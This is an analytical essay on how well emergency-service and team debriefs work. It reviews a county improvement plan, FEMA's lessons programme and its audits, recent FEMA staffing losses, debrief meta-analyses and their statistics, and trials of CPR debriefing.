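All 25 items in the plan have an owner and a start date, which is more than most corporate reviews provide. The start date is always 1 May, twelve weeks after the exercise. Nine items have no end date and are marked only "On-Going". That is reasonable for an annual review of the plan, but odd for a change in who takes command. Eight of these nine items involve more than one organisation, while 12 of the 16 items with an end date belong to a single department. The Lakeland agencies were therefore more likely to set end dates for work a department could do alone than for work that needed cooperation.

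The plan has other weaknesses. One battalion chief is a contact for 16 of the 25 items, and the contact for the plain-language training is listed only as "Leadership". Two recommendations about communications are identical, although one comes under dispatching crews and the other under radio links between agencies, so a separate point about those links may have been left out. Most of the corrective actions are to update procedures or schedule training, which a department can do without anybody behaving differently at the next crash. Five items call for another drill or exercise, which could show whether people's behavior has changed.

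### The lessons that keep coming back

A lesson is identified when somebody writes it down, but it is learned only when practice changes. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) examined how often emergency services learn the lessons they identify. Donahue and Tuohy first interviewed experienced responders informally, then read reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, excluding military operations and exercises, and noted the lessons each one highlighted. Finally, they spent a day with eleven incident managers, mostly of chief rank, who between them had worked on the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and many other emergencies.

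The managers said the same problems recur in command, communications, planning, managing resources, and dealing with the public. The reports were largely similar. In a comparison of eight incidents, from the Columbine school shooting to the SARS outbreak, leadership, planning, resource management and public relations came up in all eight.

On its own, that comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The categories are so broad that any report on a major disaster would probably mention leadership. Donahue and Tuohy also counted a topic whether the report described a success or a failure, and they used no formal coding scheme. They call the study exploratory and say that trouble in these areas is unsurprising because large incidents are so hard to manage.

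Four reports over more than a decade identified much the same problem with how emergency responses were commanded. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a Florida committee complained that no single person had been in charge. The report on the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing found that the incident command post had occupied three places in the first few hours, while other agencies set up mobile posts of their own. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that emergency agencies across the country adopt the incident command system. Two years later, the White House review of Katrina found that many federal staff in the field lacked even a basic understanding of that system. A fire chief who had worked in New Orleans told Donahue and Tuohy that you "couldn't go two blocks without running into somebody's incident command post".

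### Why they don't stick

The first reason managers give is political. Voters rarely think about emergency services until a disaster happens, and then only briefly. A careful report takes months, and by the time it appears, the money has gone to something quicker and more visible, or the officials who promised change have moved on. Political attention can also do harm. After September 11, the federal government emphasized terrorism so much that fire chiefs complained they could not prepare for the emergencies they knew they would face. The 2007 edition of HSEEP removed references to grant requirements for terrorism scenarios, although it is not clear that the chiefs' complaints were the reason.

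Agencies also find it hard to learn from other agencies' disasters. Each department sees few major incidents, so most of what it could learn comes from departments with different equipment and leaders. Agencies often write separate reports on the same event, and these can contradict each other, with nobody to settle which is right. Fear of punishment also makes the reports vaguer.

The remaining problems come after the report is written, and the managers criticized their own agencies for them. One said that writing reports made agencies feel they had learned, although nobody built the lessons into training. Agencies that adopt a new procedure seldom practise it enough to trust it, so people go back to the old one under stress. Few agencies test whether a change worked, so they find out at the next disaster. An Oklahoma City chief said that after the bombing he prepared for the next major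 incident believing his people had learned, and then met the same problems again. Exercises should reveal these problems, but each is held on a particular day and shift, so many responders miss it, and those who attend rarely get a second attempt.

In one counterexample, according to the managers, every SWAT team in the country changed its procedure for active gunmen within eighteen months of the 1999 Columbine shooting. Parents everywhere were frightened, the police involved admitted that they had handled the shooting wrongly, and a national police network sent the new procedure to every department. By contrast, fire services took five years and many deaths to establish rapid intervention teams, which rescue trapped firefighters, although many in the field knew they were needed. This comparison rests on the managers' recollections, but if they are right, the difference in speed had little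 to do with the quality of the reviews.

Donahue and Tuohy's participants wanted a national institute to check and distribute lessons, incentives for governments to act on them, and smaller exercises with fewer goals. Their cheapest suggestion was to set up a formal incident command at every event, however small, so that responders would do it by habit at large ones.

### The audit of FEMA's own lessons

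FEMA already had something like a lessons institute for its own staff. In 2003 it launched the Remedial Action Management Program to collect problems, lessons and best practices from its disaster operations, get the problems fixed and share the rest. Auditors from the DHS Office of Inspector General examined the programme between May and August 2010 by interviewing officials, reading its manuals and reports, and sitting in on one review. *FEMA's Progress in Implementing the Remedial Action Management Program* (2011) covers only the lessons and best practices, not the problems FEMA was supposed to fix. It therefore shows how well FEMA collected and shared what it knew, but gives little evidence of whether FEMA acted on it.

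FEMA's policy required a review at or near the end of every disaster operation, but team leaders sometimes held only an informal chat or no review at all. The policy also barred facilitators from running reviews in their own region, but one region used its own people for about 90 percent of its reviews. Programme officials blamed a shortage of travel money, while a headquarters official told auditors that the trips were not an overwhelming expense.

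In July 2010, the auditors watched one review, which covered several storms and floods in one region and had more than 20 participants. The participants discussed six lessons and seven best practices thoroughly but spent much of the time on wording. They judged that one lesson and four best practices mattered nationally and sent those to headquarters.

The lessons that reached headquarters did not spread widely. The database had about 70 users on average, at an agency with more than 7,000 office staff and about 9,000 reserve disaster workers. FEMA replied that the 70 were contact people who passed information on. One regional official doubted that wider distribution would be enough, because nobody looks up old lessons during a disaster, and thought the training courses had to include them. In 2007 a senior official had stopped the monthly reports to FEMA's leaders, and regional staff concluded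 that the programme was not a priority. In May 2010 the database's server failed before anyone had carried out the plan to archive it. FEMA recovered the data by November but still lacked the software to read it.

The auditors did find lessons that had changed practice. After several disasters, officials noticed that mobile centres for registering survivors were arriving too late. In later disasters, FEMA sent the centres sooner or had them ready, and so reached more people in places without electricity.

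FEMA agreed with all six recommendations, two of them on condition that the wording be changed. It promised to review every exercise and every disaster it managed or supported, in proportion to the size of the event, and to provide clearer instructions, a newsletter and quarterly reports to its leaders. It had already arranged nightly backups. It dropped its rule on facilitators, and the draft guidance only recommended that an outsider lead data collection alongside somebody local. That may have been sensible, since an insider knows the context, but the auditors had asked FEMA to follow its policy. They closed the recommendation on backups and kept the other five open until FEMA finished what it had promised.

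More than nine years later, in May 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29 percent of disasters from 2017 through 2019. FEMA also had no formal way to track corrective actions and no guidance on when to share reports with outside partners. The 2011 audit gave no percentage, so it's unclear whether FEMA had improved, but it still had not put the lesson "review every disaster" into practice.

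### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

Since then FEMA has lost many of the people who would do the reviewing. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports over 4,300 departures in fiscal year 2025, 55 percent more than the year before, from an average workforce of about 25,000. FEMA officials told GAO that the agency had lost institutional knowledge and experienced staff. FEMA also rescinded its strategic plan in 2025, and as of July 2026 it had had four acting heads and no Senate-confirmed one since January 2025. In February 2026 FEMA's national training division announced on its website that it had suspended all training that did not directly support the football World Cup.

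These facts are about staffing and training, so their effect on reviews is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A review needs somebody to run it, and people who leave take with them any lessons that nobody wrote into a procedure. A good improvement plan should partly protect against this if it assigns actions to posts rather than named people, because when a named owner resigns, the action can lapse without anybody deciding to drop it.

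In June 2026, FEMA proposed extending its approval to collect HSEEP forms from state, local and tribal governments, some of which must submit them as a condition of their grants. The notice covers improvement plans, training-and-exercise plans and requests for exercise support (Federal Register, 2026). FEMA expects 253 governments to submit 471 forms a year and spend 14,458 hours on them, or about 31 hours a form. It estimates the federal government's own cost at $80,054 a year, or around $170 a form. That would pay for little time reading each form, although other budgets may pay for analysis.

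Grants are one of the main reasons local governments use HSEEP. In *Cutting Grant Funds Cuts National Practices*, Riecker argues that federal money has long kept emergency services on common standards, including HSEEP, so cutting the money weakens the standards too. Riecker is an emergency-management consultant, and his prediction is plausible. But some of what is lost may not matter much. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study worried that exercises would become more punitive if the government used them to decide who got funding, and said that officials already reported successes and hid problems. Without a grant at stake, a county might write fewer but franker reports, or it might stop writing them.

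### When the lesson is a shortage

Agencies that seem not to learn may have understood the lesson but lacked the resources or authority to act on it. One of the chiefs asked Donahue and Tuohy where a department would find the capacity to carry out the lessons even if it read every report. FEMA's staffing supports his point. GAO found a staffing gap of about 35 percent across positions at the start of fiscal year 2022, well before the recent cuts. In November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4 percent of the agency's disaster workforce was available to deploy. Even a well-run debrief after Milton would not have supplied more trained staff.

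Lack of money does not explain every problem. A face-to-face handover of command costs almost nothing, and FEMA's failure to back up a server was not due to money either. The managers said that even radio failures came largely from agencies refusing to settle on one system and use it properly. No single chief has the authority to order the others to agree, and neither does an after-action meeting that works by consensus. The open-ended items at Lakeland seem to reflect the same problem on a small scale.

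Counting repeated lessons also exaggerates how often reviews fail. When an agency fixes a problem, later reports have no reason to mention it. Someone who reads twenty years of reports will therefore find the problems that were hardest to solve, and may wrongly conclude that reviews never solve any.

When a lesson is repeated, everybody already knows what went wrong, so it is more useful to ask what is holding up the fix, how much it would cost and who can approve it. GAO's 2020 criticism was partly about this. FEMA had known about some gaps in local capabilities since 2012 but still had not worked out the steps needed to close them, so it could not tell Congress what resources to provide. It also helps to record what is likely to happen if nobody acts, as HSEEP suggests.

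For example, one item in the Lakeland plan recommends considering a second equipment trailer for the most seriously injured casualties "as resources become available", and lists its completion date as "On-Going". Readers can't tell whether the trailer was unaffordable or the request never reached the person who sets the budget. A better entry, with details invented for illustration, would include the trailer's price ($40,000), the month when the county decides on equipment (September), and the effect of going without it (crews can treat ten critical patients at the scene instead of twenty). The county might still refuse, and in a poor year it might be right to, but the next review would start from a known decision.

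## What two meta-analyses of debriefs found

The Army's and FEMA's experience shows how organisations run reviews and where the reviews go wrong, but it is weaker evidence on whether reviews improve a team's later performance. Researchers test this by comparing people who debriefed with people who did not, or the same people before and after a debrief. Many of these studies are small, and their results vary so widely that reading only one could be misleading.

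A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on one scale and averages them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) published an early meta-analysis of debriefs, and Keiser and Arthur (2021) published a larger one.

### Putting different studies on one scale

One study might time how long a hospital team takes to start treating a patient, while another scores soldiers on a navigation course. Averaging seconds with navigation scores would be meaningless, so the researchers first convert each result into an effect size (d). This is the difference between the debriefed and comparison groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

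If teams in a simulator average 60 points without a debrief and 65 with one, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is (65 − 60) / 10, or 0.5. With a standard deviation of 20, the same five-point gain would give a d of only 0.25. The effect size therefore shows how big the gain is compared with the ordinary differences between teams. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

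The meta-analysis then averages the effect sizes, giving larger samples more weight. Results differ between studies partly by chance, especially when the samples are small. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimated how much variation chance alone would produce and treated the rest as real differences between debriefs. The size of those differences matters to anyone planning a debrief, because their own may be better or worse than the average one.

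### The 2013 average and its three outliers

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found 1,561 publications, read all the abstracts, followed up 230 articles and kept 31 studies. To qualify, a study had to measure performance before and after the debrief, report enough data to calculate an effect size, and describe a meeting with all four defining elements from the first section. They excluded psychological debriefing after trauma and any sample with participants under 16. The 31 studies contained 46 separate samples with a total N of 2,136. That total counts some teams as single units, so the number of people was higher.

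The average d was 0.67, but three samples had much larger effects than the others, at 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a d of 4.71 would be like one group of men averaging about 33 centimetres taller than another. The three studies involved teaching a safe way to move patients, simulating the management of a renewable resource, and training teams to correct themselves. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the methods or subjects that explained the large effects.

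Without those three samples, the average falls to 0.54. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report both figures but concentrate on the higher one. The lower one is the better guide for most teams, because the three samples contain only 5 percent of the units but account for about a fifth of the average, and a team can't count on getting results like theirs.

Removing them also makes the remaining results look consistent. For the trimmed set, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli give an 80 percent credibility interval of 0.35 to 0.73, which means that about four in five kinds of debrief should have a true effect within that range. They estimate that chance accounts for 79 percent of the remaining variation. They give no such interval for the full set, but it can be calculated as the average plus or minus 1.28 times the standard deviation of the true effects. With an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.61,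 it runs from −0.11 to 1.45. The negative end would mean that some debriefs make people perform worse, but it is probably an artefact of fitting a bell curve to lopsided results. Quoting 0.67 with the narrower interval combines the average of the full set with the interval of the trimmed set.

The average debrief in these studies took just under 18 minutes, and the average study held 3.28 sessions, so the gain came from about an hour of meetings. That is still not much time, but a team that holds only one 18-minute debrief should probably expect a smaller gain.

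### What the "25 percent" means

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli summarize their result by saying that debriefs improve effectiveness by about 25 percent, and other researchers often repeat this figure. Muñoz and colleagues (2022) call it a 25 percent performance improvement, and Allen and colleagues write that well-conducted debriefs can improve team effectiveness by 25 percent. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths*, an article for people who run debriefs in hospitals, gives 20 to 25 percent. Most readers will take this to mean that a team that used to process 100 cases a week will now process 125.

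The numbers don't mean that. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli print a percentage beside each effect size, under the label "percentage increase in performance", and a reader can reproduce those percentages from the normal curve without knowing anything about how much anybody produced. The steps for the headline figure are:

1. Assume that the comparison group's scores follow a bell curve. The average team in that group is at the 50th percentile, with half the group below it.
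2. The average debriefed team scores 0.67 standard deviations higher. On a bell curve, about 75 percent of scores lie below that point, so this team would be at the 75th percentile of the comparison group.
3. The difference between 75 and 50 is 25.

The same calculation works for the other results.

| Effect size (d) | Percentile of the average debriefed team | Percentile minus 50 | Percentage in the paper |
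|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60th | 10 | 10% |
| 0.41 | 66th | 16 | 16% |
| 0.54 | 71st | 21 | 21% |
| 0.67 | 75th | 25 | 25% |
| 1.20 | 88th | 38 | 38% |

The other percentages in the paper's two results tables also match, allowing for rounding. This reading is an inference from arithmetic, but the percentages are very unlikely to measure anything else. The "25 percent" is a move of 25 places in a ranking of 100 teams.

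The gain in output can't be calculated from d alone, because it also depends on how much teams differ. It could be much smaller than 25 percent or somewhat larger. For example, if hospital teams take 100 seconds on average to begin a treatment and the standard deviation is 15 seconds, an effect of 0.67 saves about 10 seconds, or 10 percent. If the standard deviation is 40 seconds, the same effect saves about 27 seconds. The gain would be 25 percent only if the standard deviation were about 37 percent of the average.

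If you picked one debriefed team and one comparison team at random, the debriefed team would do better about 68 percent of the time with a d of 0.67, and about 65 percent of the time with a d of 0.54. If debriefs had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The gain is worthwhile for an hour of meetings, but a manager who expects 25 percent more output will probably be disappointed.

### Which features of a debrief seem to matter

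Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also sorted the samples by how the researchers had run the debriefs, to see which features, called moderators, went with larger effects. The number of samples behind each average matters as much as the average.

| Comparison | Average d, all samples (number of samples) | Average d without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator / no facilitator | 0.75 (34) / 0.25 (2) | 0.53 (31) / 0.25 (2) |
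| High structure / moderate / none | 0.69 (13) / 0.54 (18) / 0.32 (1) | 0.56 (11) / 0.54 (18) / 0.32 (1) |
| Electronic aids such as video / no aids | 0.66 (33) / 0.62 (6) | 0.53 (31) / 0.62 (6) |
| Simulated task / real task | 0.70 (40) / 0.56 (6) | 0.53 (37) / 0.56 (6) |
| Team debrief, team performance measured / individual performance measured | 1.20 (10) / 0.41 (6) | 0.55 (8) / 0.41 (6) |

The claim that a facilitator makes a debrief three times as effective comes from the first row. Only two samples had no facilitator, and ten more didn't report whether they had one. Without the outliers, the ratio drops to about two. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli say there were too few unfacilitated debriefs to settle the question. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised trial, teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with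 a facilitator and 1.4 without one, although trainees with a facilitator rated their debriefing as more effective.

The evidence for structure is even weaker. A highly structured debrief follows a protocol with exact questions, while a moderately structured one has set goals but leaves the facilitator some freedom. With outliers removed, their effects differ by 0.02. The figure for unstructured debriefs comes from a single sample, listed in the table as one unit.

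The comparison between simulated and real tasks matters most to anyone who wants to use debriefs at work. All three outliers came from simulations, and without them the average benefit was slightly larger for real tasks, but only six samples, with 348 units in total, involved real work. The average was similar in medical samples (0.66) and the rest (0.69), so the benefit doesn't seem to be limited to medicine.

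A debrief is aligned when its participants, what it tries to improve and what the researchers measure are all at the same level, either the team or the individual. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli predicted larger effects for aligned debriefs, and their largest main finding was an effect of 1.20 for fully aligned team debriefs. But that group included two of the three outliers, which contained 32 of its 176 units. Leaving them out reduces the average to 0.55. The gap between aligned and misaligned team debriefs is then 0.14, with eight samples on one side and six on the other. The gap was larger for individuals, with 0.71 for aligned debriefs and 0.39 for misaligned ones, but the lower figure comes from two samples with 42 people.

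The alignment finding bears on how to measure debriefs as well as how to run them. Suppose a surgical team uses its debrief to agree on who will call for equipment, and researchers then test what each nurse knows. The test would miss any improvement the agreement made to the next operation. It is clear that evaluators should measure whatever the debrief was about, but less clear that teams will learn more by changing what they talk about.

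The length of the debrief had almost no relationship to its effect, with a correlation of 0.08. Only 17 samples reported a length, and with so few, a correlation would need to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant. This result doesn't show that length is irrelevant, but it also provides no evidence that longer debriefs work better.

### The larger meta-analysis of 2021

Keiser and Arthur pooled 107 effect sizes from 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average d of 0.79. They note that this is larger than the 2013 estimate and some of the largest effects that Arthur and three colleagues found for other training methods in 2003.

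However, the two averages don't measure the same thing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance. Keiser and Arthur counted several kinds of training outcome, which Megan Paul (2021), who summarised their paper for child welfare agencies, lists as attitudes, knowledge, processes such as communication, and task performance. Attitudes include satisfaction and confidence. People may well feel more confident after a good discussion whether or not they do the job better, so the higher average is not a reason to expect more from a debrief than the 2013 study suggested.

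The two meta-analyses almost certainly share many of their older studies, so the newer one isn't an independent confirmation either. Paul's examples of the research behind it include studies of business exercises, soldiers' navigation and students practising difficult conversations with patients, all of which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had also used. If those studies were biased, the bias affected both averages.

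Keiser and Arthur's later paper includes a larger set of comparisons. They found that alignment and objective media, such as a video or a data log of the event, helped consistently, while the effects of other features depended on the circumstances. Self-led reviews, in which the participants run the meeting themselves, worked best for teams trying to improve as teams and when combined with objective media. According to Paul's summary, individuals did better with a review led by an expert in the subject, and objective records were then less necessary.

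This may be because a person reviewing her own work needs an outside source to check her memory, while people who worked together can compare their accounts. An expert may add little to a team's review and may take over the discussion, as Salter and Klein saw Army observers do. This explanation is a guess, though. Researchers chose different formats for their own reasons, and a team that its trainers trusted to run its own review may have been better to begin with.

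The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about facilitators. The later result deserves more weight, because the earlier one depends on two samples. The meta-analyses also differ on recordings, since the 2013 study found that aids made almost no difference. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli suggested that researchers had designed these debriefs so carefully that video had little to add. It is at least as likely that six samples without aids were too few to show a difference. It is also as likely that "electronic aids" was too loose a category, because a video of the event can settle an argument about what happened but a slide presentation cannot.

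Keiser and Arthur also found that highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, while the two worked about equally well in healthcare. This is possibly because Army units have a written standard for each task and can work through it step by step. Paul's summary leaves out the military result and advises that structure is not important, which may be fine for child welfare agencies. Paul also reports that reviews longer than 20 minutes helped individuals more than teams.

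These findings suggest that a small team with no trained facilitator can run its own debriefs, and that it should bring the message log or the recording. But Paul notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training, so the advice is less certain for ordinary work.

The kind of task probably matters too. Trainees who see their score in a simulator have less left to learn from a debrief than a project team whose results come in months later. A second paper by Keiser and Arthur (2022), *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*, examined which features of the task and the training strengthen or weaken a review's effect. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had already listed questions that they could not answer from the earlier studies, such as how soon after the event to hold the debrief and whether debriefs work as well for people brought together for one job as for established teams.

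These gaps exist partly because researchers prefer tasks they can stage, repeat and score. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser looked at 113 after-action reviews in 91 studies and found that 92 percent used technology in the task itself and 52 percent used it to give feedback. A team that spends six months writing a one-off policy paper is doing very different work from the people in these studies.

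### Research on team reflexivity

A separate group of researchers studies much the same thing under the name "team reflexivity". Konradt, Otte and colleagues, in *Reflexivity in teams*, describe it as the extent to which teams reflect on how they work and adapt accordingly. In theory, teams that do this more perform better. Some teams do it without being told to. Guided reflexivity interventions are formal, structured attempts to get teams to do it, so many would also count as debriefs.

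Research on guided reflexivity has the same gap as research on debriefs. According to *Directed but Reflecting*, an article on teams whose leaders give a lot of orders, researchers have promoted guided reflexivity as good for performance but know less about the conditions under which it works. Leadership style is a good example of such a condition, because a leader who tells everybody what to do can easily tell them what the lesson was as well.

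*The effectiveness of team reflexivity interventions* (Lines, Pietsch and colleagues, 2021) is a good starting point for readers who want evidence from randomised trials alone, because it is a meta-analysis that included only those trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the intervention, so keener or more capable teams can't choose to be in one group. Neither of the debrief meta-analyses was limited to randomised trials.

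Research on teamwork training in general, which includes workshops and simulations as well as reviews, provides a useful benchmark. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) included only controlled experiments. The 51 articles that qualified, out of 16,849, covered 72 interventions and 8,439 participants, and showed medium-sized effects on both teamwork and performance. The trimmed average for debriefs, 0.54, is also medium-sized. It looks as though debriefs do about as well as other reasonable ways of training a team, and they usually take less time.

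### Whether the average is too high

The most obvious worry is practice, since people usually do better the second time they try something. In 29 of the 46 samples in the 2013 study, the researchers had no control group and measured the same people before and after the debrief. Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, used this design in a pilot study at a Swiss hospital. Each team anaesthetised one patient, debriefed with the help of an app and then anaesthetised another, while trained raters scored both attempts. If the second attempt is better, the app may be the reason, or the team may just have got used to working together that day.

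Tannenbaum and Cerasoli respond that samples with a control group showed effects about as large as those without one. The average was 0.72 with a control group and 0.63 without, or 0.52 and 0.56 with outliers removed. If practice produced most of the gain, the studies without a control group should have shown much larger effects. This is a good answer, but it doesn't fully settle the question, because the two sets of studies also differed in other ways.

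Tannenbaum and Cerasoli acknowledge that many of their studies didn't choose control groups at random, and that teams picked for debriefing might have improved anyway. For example, a hospital might start with the department whose head is enthusiastic about debriefs. Their tables don't separate the randomised studies from the others, so readers can't check how much difference this made. The control groups also received no treatment, so the comparison shows that a debrief is better than nothing but not whether it is better than another hour of practice.

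The average effect was also much larger where people rated performance (1.07) than where the researchers used an objective measure (0.58). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included self-ratings, and a team that has just agreed on how to improve is likely to think that it has improved. Outside raters may also be generous if they know who debriefed. But raters can notice good teamwork that a stopwatch can't measure, so some of the extra effect may be real. The objective figure is safer to rely on, though it still includes any outliers that used objective measures.

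The published average may also be too high, because researchers who find that a debrief made no difference may not write up the result, or journals may reject their papers. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli give three reasons to think this was not a serious problem, though they accept that they can't rule it out.

Their first reason is that a plot of effect size against sample size had a normal, symmetrical shape, whereas missing studies usually leave a gap on one side. But they also report that smaller samples tended to have larger effects, with a correlation of −0.20. This correlation was not statistically significant, but it is what you would expect if small studies with disappointing results were missing.

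They also compared published studies with unpublished ones. The unpublished studies had slightly larger effects (0.77 against 0.67), but there were only two of them, so the comparison shows almost nothing.

Their remaining argument is a calculation of how many unseen studies it would take to bring the average down. It would take 16 to pull it below 0.50 and 108 to pull it below 0.20. These figures match a simple formula, which multiplies the number of samples by the gap between the average and the target, then divides by the target. For the first figure, that is 46 × (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 16. For the trimmed set, the formula gives 43 × (0.54 − 0.50) / 0.50, which is between three and four, and 73 for the target of 0.20. So the conclusion that debriefs do more than a trivial amount of good is fairly safe, even if there are dozens of unpublished studies that found no effect. But in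 the trimmed set, four such studies would be enough to bring the average below 0.50.

One such failure appears in *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a university thesis that followed undergraduate psychology students who held reviews in fixed groups over a semester, some online and some face to face. Overall, the reviews did not improve performance, measured by grades. One thesis can't show how many similar results other theses contain, and students working for a grade are not much like a trauma team. But a search that relies mainly on journals will tend to miss this kind of work.

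No published figure for debriefs corrects for all of these problems. If we lower 0.54 to allow for missing studies and generous scoring, an effect between 0.3 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a team that runs its debriefs properly. That would move an average team to between the 62nd and 69th percentile.

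## Trials of lasting effects, real emergencies and rival methods

Most of the studies behind those averages tested people soon after a debrief, on a task much like the one they had just done. Organisations usually care more about how their people perform months later and whether anyone outside the meeting benefits. A few studies have examined these questions or compared debriefs with other uses of the time, and their results are more mixed than the averages suggest.

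### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Ellis and Davidi studied 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit on a navigation course. Each soldier had to memorise a route and then find about five points along it, alone and without using a map. After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with each soldier. In one company, the commanders asked only about problems and finished by asking for three things to improve. In the other, they also asked which decisions had worked, and the three things could include habits worth keeping.

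A soldier's score depended almost entirely on how many points he found and how fast. Over the three exercises after the first of these reviews, the company that discussed its successes improved from an average of 46 to 76, while the failures-only company went from 54 to 71. The difference in improvement was only just statistically significant, and the company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. Ellis and Davidi respond that it also overtook the other company, but it did so by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Davidi, who knew what the study was meant to show, also sat in on every review to check that the commanders kept to the format.

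The interviews are more convincing. Ellis and Davidi asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure in detail, and counted the elements (causes and effects) in their explanations. After a week of the new reviews, the first company's explanations of success had grown from about four elements to seven, while the failures-only company's had stayed at four. Two months later the failures-only company switched to the new reviews as well, and its explanations also grew to about seven elements. With so few soldiers, that second rise fell just short of statistical significance, but the same change had followed the new reviews in two companies at two different times.

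Reviews that covered successes took less than a minute longer on average, so a team risks little by copying them.

### How long the gains last

People lose skills they don't use, and a review might slow the loss by making them think harder about what they did. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) tested this with students at a Chilean university, who played a computer game about escaping from a burning office building. They earned points mainly for getting out quickly and unhurt. After each of four practice sessions, half the students had a ten-minute review in pairs, in which a research assistant asked six questions about what they had intended, what had happened and what they would do next time. The others read passages of literature and answered questions about them.

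About 12 weeks later, 84 of the original 96 students came back and tried to escape from a simulated hotel fire. The average score fell from 1,407 to 1,301 among those who had held reviews, and from 1,293 to 1,271 among the others. The review group's average fell more and then recovered faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The trial is a poor test of whether the benefit of a review fades, because the reviews had produced no measurable benefit to begin with. Between the first and last of the four practice sessions, the students who held reviews gained 303 points and the others gained 326. The game showed everybody their score straight after each session, which may have left little for a review to add. Both groups also filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had a clear objective for the next session, which may have prompted the comparison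 group to reflect as well. Muñoz and colleagues calculated that they had an 86 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

The students who held reviews did rate their learning higher after every session, by close to one standard deviation. A trainer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the reviews worked very well.

Morgan and colleagues (2009), in *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation debriefing on the performance of practicing anaesthetists*, found a small gain from debriefing over a longer period. They put working anaesthetists through a simulated emergency, then randomly assigned them to a debrief, material to study at home, or nothing. Six to nine months later, they tested them in a different emergency. The debriefed group's average score on a checklist of correct actions rose from 66.8 to 70.3 percent. Home study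 did no better than nothing, so the researchers merged those two groups, whose scores stayed the same.

This is modest evidence. The gain was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had complete results for 58 of the 74 people they recruited. On a second measure, an overall rating of performance, both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. But the anaesthetists had only one session, and Muñoz and colleagues think that may have been too little to show what debriefs can do. Another trial they discuss gave medical residents six practice sessions with reviews, but compared them with residents who had not practised on the simulator at all, so it can't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the practice.

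Both experiments stopped the reviews and then measured what effect remained, but most teams would do better to keep reviewing. In *A Quasi-Experimental Study of After-Event Reviews and Leadership Development*, DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2012) followed 173 people through four leadership development experiences over nine months. Reviews helped, especially for people who were conscientious, emotionally stable and open to new experience, and who already had plenty of similar experience. If that holds elsewhere, the newest members of a team may get less out of a debrief than experienced members. But quasi-experiments usually don't assign treatment purely at random, and leadership is harder to score than navigation.

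In the fire game, both groups had beaten their scores from 12 weeks earlier by their second session back. This short practice restored more skill than the reviews had preserved, which suggests that for rare tasks, a short practice run before the skill is needed is an easier alternative to reviews.

### Debriefs after cardiac arrests

Hospitals offer the best test of debriefs in real emergencies, partly because some defibrillators record how deep and fast staff press on a patient's chest. Researchers can therefore measure the process (what staff did) separately from the outcome (what happened to the patient), and the two often don't match.

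*Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing* (Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues, 2008) tested a year of weekly 45-minute sessions at the University of Chicago's hospital, in which trainee doctors reviewed recordings of the previous week's attempts at cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Interdisciplinary ICU Cardiac Arrest Debriefing Improves Survival Outcomes* (Wolfe, Zebuhr and colleagues, 2014) tested similar sessions at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, but everyone who worked in the intensive care unit was invited, and about 25 people usually came. Both studies compared patients treated after the sessions began with earlier patients at the same hospital. In both periods, defibrillators gave staff feedback during resuscitation.

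Two later studies had comparison groups from the same period. *The system-wide effect of real-time audiovisual feedback and postevent debriefing* (Couper, Kimani and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,395 adults at three British hospitals. In the second phase, one hospital introduced defibrillators that gave real-time feedback, another introduced these defibrillators and debriefs, and the third changed nothing. *Effect of Physiologic Point-of-Care Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Training on Survival* (Sutton, Wolfe and colleagues, 2022) covered 18 American children's intensive care units. It randomised whether and when each hospital would introduce a package of 48 bedside practice sessions and one debrief per unit per month.

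| Study | Compared with | Quality of CPR | Survival to discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelson and colleagues | Same hospital, an earlier year | Better: compressions 50 mm deep against 44 mm, 13 breaths a minute against 18 | 7.4% against 8.9% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Same unit, an earlier 18 months | Better: 61% of half-minute stretches met every target, against 29% | 52% against 33%, just short of statistical significance |
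| Couper and colleagues | A hospital that changed nothing | No measured gain | No measured gain |
| Sutton and colleagues | Units giving their usual care | Not a main outcome | 58.0% against 56.8% |

The Chicago sessions clearly coincided with better CPR. The staff also restored a heartbeat in 59 percent of patients, up from 45 percent. But only about nine patients in each group left the hospital alive, too few for the study to detect a moderate effect on survival in either direction.

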